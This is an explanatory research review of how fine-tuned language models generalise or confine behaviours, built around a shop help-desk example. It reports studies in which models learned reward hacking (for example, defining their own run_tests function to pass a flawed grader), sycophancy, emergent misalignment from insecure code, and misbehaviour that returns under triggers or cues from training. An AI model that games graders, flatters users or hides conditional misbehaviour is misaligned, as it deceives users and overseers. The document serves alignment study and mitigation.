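Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write imitation and reinforcement learning in the same form. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

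average over the model's own replies y of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is the reward and ∇ log π is the direction that most increases the log-probability of y. Imitating a training reply y* gives the same expression with

r(x, y) = 1/π(y* | x) if y = y*, and 0 otherwise

Imitation therefore works like reinforcement learning that rewards only an exact copy of the training reply, so even a paraphrase gets no reward.

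In self-distillation, the training updates cancel on average at the start. Suppose the model writes "ask" after "Please" 1% of the time. Each of those replies pushes the score of "ask" up by 0.99, and each of the other 99% pushes it down by 0.01, so the average push is zero. But 500 replies are a small sample, and a trainer usually goes through them several times, so the cancellation is imperfect. The model also changes during training while the replies stay the same, so they gradually become off-policy.

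Reinforcement learning may change the model even less if it already behaves in the way being rewarded. The flag experiments used GRPO, a method that compares several replies to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every reply follows the instruction and the reward measures nothing else, all the replies get the same reward, so GRPO makes none of them more likely.

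The flag experiments compared four methods at the same learning rate, batch size, LoRA rank and number of steps: imitation, self-distillation and reinforcement learning with two reward functions. At first, imitation seemed clearly the most likely to make the model ignore the untrained half of a rule, but self-distillation looked stronger under the stricter check on the models' other abilities. The researchers' other broad conclusions did not change, including that imitation caused collapses more readily than reinforcement learning.

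Self-distillation was noticeably more effective on rules with a threshold than on direct instructions. For imitation, the number of steps before a collapse also depended on which model wrote the replies. The researchers did not choose their rules at random, so the comparison shows which methods tend to be stronger, but not how often each would damage a typical rule.

The comparison also doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally keeps behaviour local. In the flag experiments, the model already did what the training prompts asked, so the reward had little to change. OpenAI's models at first mentioned goblins in only some replies, so the reward could favour those replies, and the habit spread well beyond the Nerdy personality.

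### Why can SFT generalise poorly but spread habits widely?

Research on reasoning tasks often describes SFT as generalising less than reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares the two on tasks that include navigating a visual environment. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised to new rules and unfamiliar images, while those trained with SFT appeared to memorise the training rules. The model still needed a first round of SFT to stabilise its output format.

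The training data may explain part of this difference. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. It also notes that SFT on another model's replies sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning.

*RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) addresses a related question: why reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than imitation does. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model already writes sometimes, which favours solutions close to the original model. Imitation pulls the model towards the training replies, however unlikely it was to write them.

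A method with poor generalisation can still spread a tone to every subject. A habit is much easier to carry over than a correct answer, because it can be the same every time, while a correct answer depends on the details of each prompt. A model that applies an old rule after the rule has changed has failed to generalise by a test of task performance, but by the definition used here its trained behaviour has transferred to a new context. The same is true of a help-desk model that answers Dutch customers in English.

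Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, found habits spreading between tasks when skills did not. They used LoRA to fine-tune the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 examples of one task at a time, then tested it on the others. These are some of the accuracies:

| Training data | School maths problems | Arithmetic with large numbers | Writing code | Sentiment of product reviews |
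|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 63.6% |
| School maths | 45.0% | 5.4% | 20.5% | 46.1% |
| Large-number arithmetic | 13.4% | 24.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% |
| Code | 19.2% | 8.5% | 29.4% | 70.9% |

Training on code improved school maths more than training on arithmetic did. Krishna and colleagues attribute this partly to length, because the code examples were closer in length to the maths solutions, while the arithmetic answers were much shorter. After training on tasks with written answers, models often replied to other tasks at a length between the original model's usual length and that of the training data. Code could also teach a model to work in steps, but a model that has learned to give short answers may well stop before solving a problem it could have solved at greater length.

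### Changing the loss on each token

SFT pulls hardest on tokens that the model considers unlikely. Wu and colleagues blame the factor 1/π for much of SFT's poor generalisation, and their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability p:

DFT loss for one token = −p × log p

Training treats the first p as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The pull on the correct token's score is then p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. For the help-desk tokens, with the probabilities assumed earlier, this gives:

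| Correct token | Probability | Pull under SFT | Pull under DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm style | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| "ask" in place of "take" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Later words of the referral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

DFT cuts the training signal for a style token to 30% but the signal for "ask", the token that decides the referral, to 1%, so "ask" becomes 30 times weaker relative to the style. The referral is the behaviour the shop most wants the model to learn, so this works against the shop, though it would be useful if "ask" were a mistake in the data.

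The argument against 1/π is also weaker than it looks, because the factor is large for an improbable reply, but the model in the formula samples that reply correspondingly rarely, and the two effects cancel. In ordinary SFT, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Wu and colleagues describe the comparison with reinforcement learning as a theoretical lens.

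Their results in mathematics are nevertheless strong. They trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged each model's accuracy over five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. On one set of olympiad problems, SFT lowered its accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%.

DFT did much worse in a later comparison by Wang, Bi and colleagues (*LP-SFT*, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixture of mathematics, code and general requests, and measured how often the model solved a problem in one attempt and in at least one of several attempts.

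| Training method | Maths, 1 attempt | Maths, 16 attempts | Code, 1 attempt | Code, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 89.4% | 69.6% | 87.9% |
| SFT | 51.6% | 85.8% | 57.1% | 81.5% |
| DFT | 40.1% | 62.2% | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| LP-SFT | 64.2% | 89.2% | 69.2% | 85.7% |

Extra attempts helped the DFT model far less than the others, presumably because its attempts were so alike. Wang and colleagues also counted how many alternatives to the correct token fell from a probability of at least 5% in the original model to below 0.1% after training on general requests. The share was between 3.7% and 13.3% with ordinary SFT and about 70% with DFT. The two papers used different models and data, and the Qwen3 model was already good at the tests before training. DFT may help a model use a skill it has barely begun to show but harm a model that already has several good ways to answer.

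LP-SFT, Wang and colleagues' own method, keeps the full pull on the correct token and adds a penalty for changing the proportions among the alternatives. At each position, it takes the original model's ten most probable tokens and removes the correct one if it is among them. It then rescales the rest to sum to one under both the original model (q̂) and the trained model (p̂). The loss is

loss = −log p(y) + μ × Σ_v q̂(v) log [q̂(v) / p̂(v)]

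where the sum runs over the alternatives and μ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave "take" 0.90 and "use" 0.06, the probability of "ask" can still rise to almost 1, but "take" should stay 15 times as probable as "use". The method can therefore teach the referral at full strength on the training questions. It places no direct constraint on a question about shampoo, because the penalty applies only to positions in the training replies.

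It may be better to weight unlikely tokens according to why they are unlikely. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a low probability can mean either that the model is unsure or that it confidently prefers something else. Some methods reduce the token's weight only in the second case, on the assumption that the training reply is probably unreliable there. But the model confidently prefers "take" to the referral, so these methods would reduce the referral's weight too.

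Li and colleagues also argue that reducing a token's weight can prevent an unwanted change but cannot reverse one the model has already learned. Their method, SCALE, trains a LoRA adapter in the usual way, freezes it, and then trains small gates to make the model's predictions more certain. The gates multiply the adapter's effect at each token, by a negative number to reverse it or by more than 1 to strengthen it. SCALE raised the average maths score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 37.8%, about 5 points above DFT.

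Li and colleagues acknowledge that certainty is a useful guide only if the model already leans towards the right answer. If the shop's model still leaned towards giving a dose when a customer asked about a new medicine, the gates might weaken the referral further. Li, Wu, Wang and their colleagues mainly measured mathematics, code and general knowledge, after training on datasets far larger than the shop's. We don't yet know how these losses affect the spread of a tone or a conditional rule.

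### A lower learning rate for longer

In the flag experiments, reported in August 2026, training at a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as many steps sometimes had a very different effect on the loss of a conditional rule than training at the original rate.

The experiments used learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. In one, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, and every training prompt had the flag at 0. At a high rate, the model soon mentioned elephants regardless of the flag. A rule that disappeared after S steps at the high rate could survive 6N × S steps at a rate N times lower, and 50N × S steps in some settings, where N ranged from 6 to 30.

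Suppose a rule disappears after 20 steps. At a tenth of the learning rate, it might still be there after 1,200 steps, or in some settings after 10,000, although one would expect it to disappear after 200. The researchers found the same pattern with a rule about answering in Spanish or English, and with a smaller Qwen model that they trained to reward hack on request and then told not to.

Random variation in the gradients could explain an effect of this size. The model already does what the training prompts ask, so the gradients may have no strong common direction. If they pointed in random directions, their effects would partly cancel, and the change in the weights would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. A rate N times lower would then need N² times as many steps to move the weights equally far. For N between 6 and 30, that is 6 to 30 times as many steps as the researchers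 had expected. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't show why random changes would remove the rule in particular.

Many of the models that lost a rule at high learning rates also did worse on olympiad problems or at following instructions. A little more training, on as few as 40 selected replies to problems like those in the affected test, often restored most of the lost performance without greatly changing how the model behaved on the test prompts. The original model or a weaker one wrote these replies. Ten steps of training on olympiad solutions could hardly have taught a model olympiad mathematics, so the researchers concluded that the high rate had suppressed the ability rather than removed it, though they said this needs more study.

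Repeated runs varied fourfold, so a sixfold difference in one experiment is only modest evidence. The consistent direction across settings and the differences of up to fiftyfold are harder to attribute to chance. Many rules also collapsed at 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a low learning rate does not always prevent collapse.

### Predicting spread from one subject to another

Mukherjee and colleagues asked how often a model gives unsafe advice in other subjects, given how often it does so in its training subject. They fine-tuned five chat models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families on bad medical or sports advice, or on sycophantic replies that agree with users' mistakes. They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². For one Qwen model, they also varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

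They plotted the two rates against each other after a probit transform. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1 and that of 16% is about −1. The transform stretches out the rates near 0% and 100%, where a plot of the raw percentages would crowd them together. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a straight line:

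Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour rises elsewhere as it rises in training, and α sets the height of the line. When the researchers trained all the layers, the models mostly fell on one line for each pair of subjects.

For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so the two rates were about equal. A model that endorses 80% of users' legal mistakes should endorse about 80% of their financial mistakes. The slope β was usually lower for unsafe advice. From medicine to do-it-yourself, it was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge. With a slope of 0.6, training that raises unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84% (one probit unit) would raise unsafe do-it-yourself advice by 0.6 units, for example from 20% to 40%.

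Some of the close fit is unsurprising, because the learning rates ranged from ones that barely trained the models to ones that trained them very heavily, and both measured rates would rise together over such a range. Predicting results for a model left out of the fit is a harder test. In these tests, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the left-out model's average.

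The measured rates also depend on the judge's criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues had more than 547,000 replies judged twice. The judge marked 25.4% as unsafe under their own criteria, but only 4.3% under the stricter criteria from the original research on emergent misalignment. The relationship was still close to a straight line under the stricter criteria, so a developer could probably use such a line with either set, but not combine rates from both.

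Changing the learning rate mostly moved a model along the line relating unsafe advice in the training subject to unsafe advice elsewhere. LoRA rank and weight decay had little effect on the line's slope, which varied by at most 0.13 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. These settings can reduce the spread of unsafe advice, but mainly by making the model give less of it in the training subject too. A trainer who wants the full behaviour in one subject and little of it elsewhere needs to change the line itself.

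### Training only some of the layers

Mukherjee and colleagues changed the line by training only three consecutive layers and freezing the rest. For unsafe advice, the slope generally fell as they moved these layers from the start of the network towards the end. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. From medicine to do-it-yourself, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. At the lower slope, the rise from 50% to 84% in medicine would take do-it-yourself from 20% to 32% instead of 40%.

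A lower slope does not always mean less spread, because the line may also be higher. The researchers therefore paired models that gave unsafe advice at nearly the same rate in the training subject. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the rate in other subjects by a median of about 2 percentage points. Among pairs where both models gave unsafe advice in at least half of their replies in the training subject, the median reduction was 28 points. Most of the pairs came from a single Qwen model, so the reduction may differ in other models.

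Training only the last layers can also limit useful transfer. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, the slope for its performance on other kinds of text and in other languages was lower when they trained later layers. If the shop trained only the last layers, it might keep a sales pitch from spreading but also make the referral less likely to spread to new medicines.

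The choice of layers made almost no difference to how far sycophancy spread. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that the model treats other subjects like the training subject. The form of the prompts may also contribute. In their examples, users introduce themselves and state a mistaken belief, whether about law or medicine, so a model could learn to agree with any message of that form, largely regardless of subject.

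Nobody knows why unsafe advice stays local when it is trained into the last layers. Weaker influence on general behaviour does not seem to fully explain it. When the researchers added an "unsafe" direction to the activations without training the model, the middle layers had the strongest effect, but the slope showed no consistent trend from early layers to late ones.

### Do the two results on learning rate conflict?

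The August study found that the learning rate can determine whether a rule disappears, even after allowing for the number of steps. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the learning rate mostly moves a model along a fixed line. These results are compatible because the experiments started from different points.

In the flag experiments, the model already showed the trained behaviour on nearly every training prompt. Plotted on Mukherjee and colleagues' axes, the results would form an almost vertical line, because the rate in training would stay close to 100% while the rate on the test prompts rose from near 0% to near 100%. One could not tell from the rate in training how far the behaviour had spread. Unsafe advice, by contrast, was largely new to the models, so a higher learning rate increased it both in the training subject and elsewhere.

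The studies also differed in training time. Mukherjee and colleagues' standard run had 128 steps at every learning rate, so a lower rate also meant less training overall. The August study gave the lower rates many more steps to catch up. To test whether a low rate confines new behaviour too, a researcher could train one model on bad medical advice at a low rate until it gave such advice as often as a model trained at a high rate, then compare the two models' advice on other subjects.

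Until someone does this, the evidence suggests that a low learning rate could help the model keep following the shop's instruction to answer Dutch customers in Dutch. It gives little reason to expect that a low rate would let the model learn to sell vitamins pushily without selling everything else that way too.

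## How can a trainer confine a behaviour or make it carry over?

A trainer can keep an unwanted trait from spreading by asking for it in the training prompts, or by penalising the model for changing its replies to other prompts. Both methods can work well, but a trait that seems to have disappeared may come back when a prompt resembles the training data. To make a sparse rule carry over, a trainer mostly needs better examples, including close cases where the rule doesn't apply.

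### Spanish in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 also answered ordinary chat requests in Spanish and in capitals. To teach only the capitals, a trainer could translate the training answers into English, but Tan and colleagues instead added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. Tested without this prompt, the model almost never spoke Spanish but still often used capitals. A training prompt that requested capitals instead had the opposite result.

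This method, inoculation prompting, separated the two traits less evenly in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. After training with a request for capitals, the model gave all its replies in ordinary Spanish under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". After training with a request for Spanish, it gave only 35% of its replies in English capitals under the same prompt, and the rest mostly showed both traits or neither. Adding "Be concise" to the test prompt raised the figure to 75%.

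The method also works when the traits appear in different examples. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which half of the replies were in Spanish and half in French, and the model then replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the request for Spanish to the Spanish half only, the model reliably replied in French.

Their explanation is that the request makes Spanish less surprising, so most of what remains to learn is the capitals.

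An experiment with invented characters gives good evidence that the model hasn't merely tied Spanish to the presence of an extra prompt, as it might with any prompt. Tan and colleagues trained the Qwen model to answer in German under "You are Alice" and in Spanish under "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German replies, all under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first round, the same further training made the model answer in German as Bob. The Alice prompt kept German from spreading to Bob only if the model had already learned to answer in German as Alice. In another version, where Alice stood for capitals, the effect was weaker, and the researchers don't know why.

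Inoculation can also limit the broad change that usually comes with a narrow habit while leaving the habit in place. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. A placebo prompt about writing code did not help. Small differences in wording mattered, and "You are evil" worked much less well than prompts containing "malicious".

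### Which request works best?

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method and tested it on four kinds of flawed data: code that passes only the visible test, restaurant reviews that always pair a mention of ambiance with a high score, praise for users' mathematics, and toxic but persuasive Reddit comments. In each case, suitable requests reduced the unwanted behaviour without greatly reducing what else the model learned. Even when every training example was a reward hack, a Qwen model wrote more correct solutions after training than before under two of the four requests tested.

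They also offer a rough formula for how much of a trait the model will learn. Let T be the rate at which the model shows the trait, and T* its rate in the training replies. If training brings the model to T* under the training prompt, the change there is T* minus the rate that the request alone produced. Suppose that a share k of this change carries over to prompts without the request. Then

T(after, no request) − T(before, no request) ≈ k × [T* − T(before, with request)]

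Suppose a shop's agent recommends an extra product in 80% of her replies, and the shop wants the model to learn her warmth but not her selling. The original model recommends something in 5% of replies, or 70% if the prompt requests it. If k is 0.9, training with the request in the prompt should add 0.9 × (80 − 70) = 9 percentage points, so the model would recommend products in about 14% of replies when the request is absent. Training without the request would raise that to about 80%. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

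The formula suggests choosing the request that most increases the unwanted trait in the original model, which a trainer can measure without any fine-tuning. Across the four datasets, the correlation between this measure and how well the inoculation worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The measure was useless for a pretrained Qwen model that didn't follow the request.

A request can also stop the model from learning something the trainer wants. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief replies and requested brevity, the model still learned nearly all of the playfulness. When the replies were playful and empathetic, requesting playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic. The shop could have this problem if it requested a friendly salesperson, because the original model would then be warm as well as pushy.

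Inoculation can also suppress the wrong part of a behaviour. In the mathematics data, requests to praise the user reduced the praise but not the agreement with wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Early experiments on two of the datasets suggested that inoculation weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to show the bad behaviour when a user requested it.

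### Misalignment that returns with the training context

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good examples into the bad data, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the bad behaviour seem acceptable, as inoculation does. All three could make models look well behaved on the usual open-ended questions. The researchers then asked similar questions that included some feature of the training data, such as an instruction to answer as a Python string.

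| Remedy and data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary test | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing: 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing: 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat replies | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
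| Inoculation against a Hitler persona | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

These remedies still reduce misalignment. In the original experiments on insecure code, cues from training raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, so most of the rates in the table are well below those of an untreated model. Later training on ordinary chat worked particularly well, and the remaining misalignment came mostly from two of the eight questions.

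Testing with educational prompts helps show whether the models in Betley and colleagues' educational control, which were trained on code requested for a class, had learned to misbehave only after such requests. This was partly true of GPT-4.1. With an educational prompt, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, so the stated educational purpose seems to have prevented most of the harm in that model.

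Inoculation left the least predictable cues for the trained behaviour. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In the Hitler experiment, the training prompt was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of replies. With the training prompt restored, the inoculated models did so in nearly all replies. Some also did so under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt but shares most of its words.

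The effect varied widely between training runs. Under one related prompt, the rate was 0% in some models and 90% in others. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to the one used in training.

This pattern follows from the training loss. In a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat, the chat examples penalise misbehaviour in conversation, but nothing penalises it after a request for code. A model that misbehaves only in contexts that look like code therefore fits the mixture better than one that always or never misbehaves, so the model learns to misbehave only in those contexts.

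Dubiński and colleagues looked for ways to weaken these leftover effects when using inoculation. Training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, rather than answers written by a Qwen model, reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment fell from 18.4% in the original setup to 3.1% when the training replies included the reasoning of the model that wrote them. The reasoning probably accounts for only part of that fall, because replies from the same reasoning model with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%.

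### What should a test include?

A trainer can't tell from ordinary questions alone whether a remedy removed a behaviour or confined it. The trainer should also ask those questions under the exact training prompt, under prompts that share its wording or reverse its meaning, and in the format and subject of the training examples. The trainer can take these cues from the training data, but someone without the data would struggle to guess them.

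Detecting rare behaviour also takes many samples. If 0.41% of replies are misaligned, a test of 100 replies would find none of them about two times in three. Averages over questions can hide a problem too. As the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data rose, its average rate over all eight questions under the coding prompt kept rising, but the rate for one question fell at some points. Because results vary between runs, a clean result from one fine-tuned model is weak evidence about another trained on the same data.

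### A penalty for changing under other prompts

Zhao and colleagues deliberately confine behaviour with persona-preserving regularisation. This method adds a penalty whenever the model departs from its original predictions under the default prompt, the one with no added system message. Let f₀ be the original model and f_θ the one in training. For a request x and a training reply y, the loss is

loss = −log f_θ(y | training prompt, x) + KL( f₀(· | default prompt, x) ‖ f_θ(· | default prompt, x) )

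averaged over the training data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. At each position in a reply it equals

KL(f₀ ‖ f_θ) = Σ_v f₀(v) × log [f₀(v) / f_θ(v)]

where v runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two models agree. If the original model gave "take" a probability of 0.9 and "ask" 0.1, and training under another prompt moved both to 0.5, the penalty at that position would be 0.37 nats.

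A simpler version, called replay, needs no change to the loss. The trainer has the original model answer requests under the default prompt and adds these replies to the training data. Zhao and colleagues tested both versions by training models to mention goblins and to reward hack under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which behaviour usually spreads. Each cell gives the behaviour's rate under the training prompt, then its average rate under other prompts.

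| Model | Method | Mentioning goblins | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.0%, 39.4% | 69.0%, 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Penalty | 61.0%, 4.5% | 74.2%, 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 62.7%, 4.0% | 85.1%, 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.1%, 50.5% | 87.9%, 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Penalty | 64.0%, 6.1% | 86.7%, 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replay | 64.7%, 5.4% | 86.7%, 25.0% |

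The penalty also confined misalignment from risky financial advice. Without the penalty, Llama models trained with a trigger gave misaligned answers 28% to 49% of the time when the trigger was absent. The penalty reduced this to 2% to 5% and left the rate about the same when the trigger was present.

Surprisingly, holding the model steady under one prompt also held it steady under many others, such as prompts to be a cyborg or a noir detective. This supports the persona hierarchy model, in which the default persona influences replies under every prompt, but it could also happen if those prompts simply depend on many of the same weights as the default prompt. None of the other prompts in the trigger experiment resembled the trigger. Given Dubiński and colleagues' results, near-copies of the trigger would probably bring back some of the misalignment.

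### Reinforcement learning with the same penalty

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader called a function named run_tests, which the model could define itself, so an empty function earned as much reward as a correct solution. For this experiment, they reversed the order of the two models in the penalty and computed it on the new model's own replies, so that the penalty was large when the new model wrote something the original model would almost never have written. They gave the penalty a weight of 0.05.

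They compared this with an ordinary penalty for departing from the original model, and with inoculation, in which the training prompt explained the loophole and told the model to exploit it. All the figures below come from tests without that instruction.

| Training method | Correct solutions, programmer prompt | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, no system prompt | Hacking when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
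| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation | 39.1% | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The persona-preserving penalty nearly eliminated hacking and kept most of the gain in correct solutions. That gain was small. The rise from 38.0% to 44.2% is about nine more of the 150 test problems, and results varied by several points between the three runs. The reduction in hacking, however, is far too large to be noise.

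Inoculation did poorly on both measures. This may be because a model that is told about the loophole from the start can collect the full reward without solving anything, so training does little to improve its programming. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation worked much better in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, where it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. But that figure is for the broader misbehaviour that follows from reward hacking, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured the hacking itself.

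Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the penalty here also suppressed hacking under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model trained by reinforcement has to produce a behaviour before the reward can strengthen it, and the penalty made the hack less likely to appear. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples supply the behaviour directly. If a company wanted to reward a harmless quirk under one personality prompt, this penalty might therefore keep the model from ever learning it.

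### Removing a concept during training

Both methods so far work through prompts. Tan and colleagues contrast inoculation with methods that change the model's activations during training, such as concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. The trainer first identifies a direction in the activations that represents an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method removes that direction from the activations h. For a direction u of length 1, this means

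h′ = h − (h · u) u

The model then can't lower its loss by using that direction, so it has to fit the examples another way. The trainer needs to know which concept to remove and where to find it, but doesn't need a prompt that produces the trait. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature would be a natural candidate to remove when training on insecure code. A direction for pushy selling might be hard to separate from warmth. Wichers and colleagues had the same difficulty with playfulness and empathy.

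### Examples on both sides of a rule

The shop, by contrast, wants the pharmacist rule to apply to medicines and situations that its five examples don't cover, but not to products such as shampoo.

Training on contrasting cases is the best-supported method. One of Dubiński and colleagues' datasets contained recipes with a poisonous ingredient if the dish was fish and ordinary recipes otherwise. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to three general questions. When the researchers set these questions in the context of a seafood dinner, the maritime industry and a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. The ordinary recipes seem to have taught it to limit the behaviour to fish, but within that subject the behaviour still spread from recipes to business advice. The rates are low, and harmful behaviour may not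 spread in the same way as a referral. But the shop needs the same pattern, with the behaviour confined to one subject and transferring within it.

The flag experiments and Wang and colleagues' trigger experiment both indicate that a model learns a condition when the condition is useful for fitting the examples. The most useful contrasts probably differ from a medicine question in only one respect. "How many of these tablets can I take in a day?" and "How many of these tablets does the dishwasher need?" share nearly all their words, so the model has to use the remaining difference. The advice to write such close pairs is based more on this argument than on a direct comparison between close and distant contrasts.

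The evidence for varying the wording is also partly indirect. Rephrasing facts in training helped models use them, and training on a wider range of constraints helped models obey new ones. The closest evidence about a rule comes from Bianchi and colleagues, whose models refused harmful instructions less reliably after training only on harmful questions. The shop's training examples should therefore include customers who ask questions, give instructions and tell long stories, though we don't know how many forms are needed.

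### Should the training prompt state the rule?

If the live system prompt will always contain the pharmacist rule, stating the rule in training keeps the training and live prompts consistent. If the model has to follow the rule when the prompt doesn't state it, putting the rule in every training prompt is likely to backfire, because a stated rule is an inoculation prompt for the behaviour it describes.

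Suppose the original model refers medicine questions 95% of the time when the prompt states the rule, and the training replies refer them 100% of the time. The model has only 5 percentage points left to learn, so Wichers and colleagues' formula implies that at most about 5 points can carry over to prompts that don't state the rule. This example applies the formula to a wanted behaviour, which they did not test in this form.

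Tan and colleagues tested a prompt that stated a condition. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the user's message and 6,000 of secure code without it. Normally, the trained model gave misaligned answers whenever the trigger was present. When every training prompt stated that the model was malicious only if the user's message contained an unusual token, the trigger lost most of its effect under ordinary prompts. The prompt "Refer customers to a pharmacist, but only if they ask about medicines" has the same form, so training with it could also suppress the referral under ordinary prompts.

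The shop could state the rule in some training prompts and leave it out of others. In the experiment with Spanish and French, the model learned the language of the examples that didn't request one. By analogy, the model should learn the rule mostly from the medicine examples that don't state it. The examples that do state it should help the model keep following the rule when a prompt includes it.

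### Reasons and documents

A model can learn more about a rule's scope from a reason than from a referral. "Please ask your pharmacist" fits any question about health, while "the safe dose depends on your other medicines" applies to cough syrup but not to shampoo. Kim and Kim's experiments support this, since training on reasons alone greatly reduced over-refusal. Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with reasoning is consistent with this, but its reasoning explained why a wrong answer was acceptable, and its aim was to stop a behaviour from spreading.

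Documents that describe a rule are a less reliable substitute for examples. Such documents alone made Berglund and colleagues' model answer in German as Pangolin, but in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* they changed the attitudes that models expressed but not their behaviour on practical tasks. After training on a policy document, the shop's model might explain the pharmacist rule correctly but still give out doses. Questions and answers about the rule seem a better choice for a small dataset, because that format worked much better for facts.

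### A revised dataset for the help desk

The shop first has to decide what the rule covers. Referring every message that mentions a medicine would send a customer to a pharmacist to find out when a parcel will arrive. Suppose it settles on requests for advice about taking or giving a medicine, including to pets. It could then replace the original 500 replies with these 600:

| Examples | Number | Purpose |
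|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shop requests under the help-desk prompt | 400 | Teach the warm, brief tone |
| Requests for medicine advice under the help-desk prompt | 40 | Teach the referral |
| Requests for medicine advice under other prompts or none, answered in a plain tone | 20 | Separate the referral from the help-desk prompt and the tone |
| Close cases that need a direct answer | 60 | Show where the referral stops |
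| Questions about the rule and its reasons | 20 | Make the scope explicit |
| Ordinary requests with no system prompt, answered by the original model | 60 | Keep the tone with the help desk |

These numbers are a reasonable starting point and don't come from an experiment. With the probabilities assumed earlier, the referrals would now account for about 650 nats of loss instead of 54, and the warm style for about 12,500. The ratio of style loss to referral loss falls from 222:1 to about 19:1.

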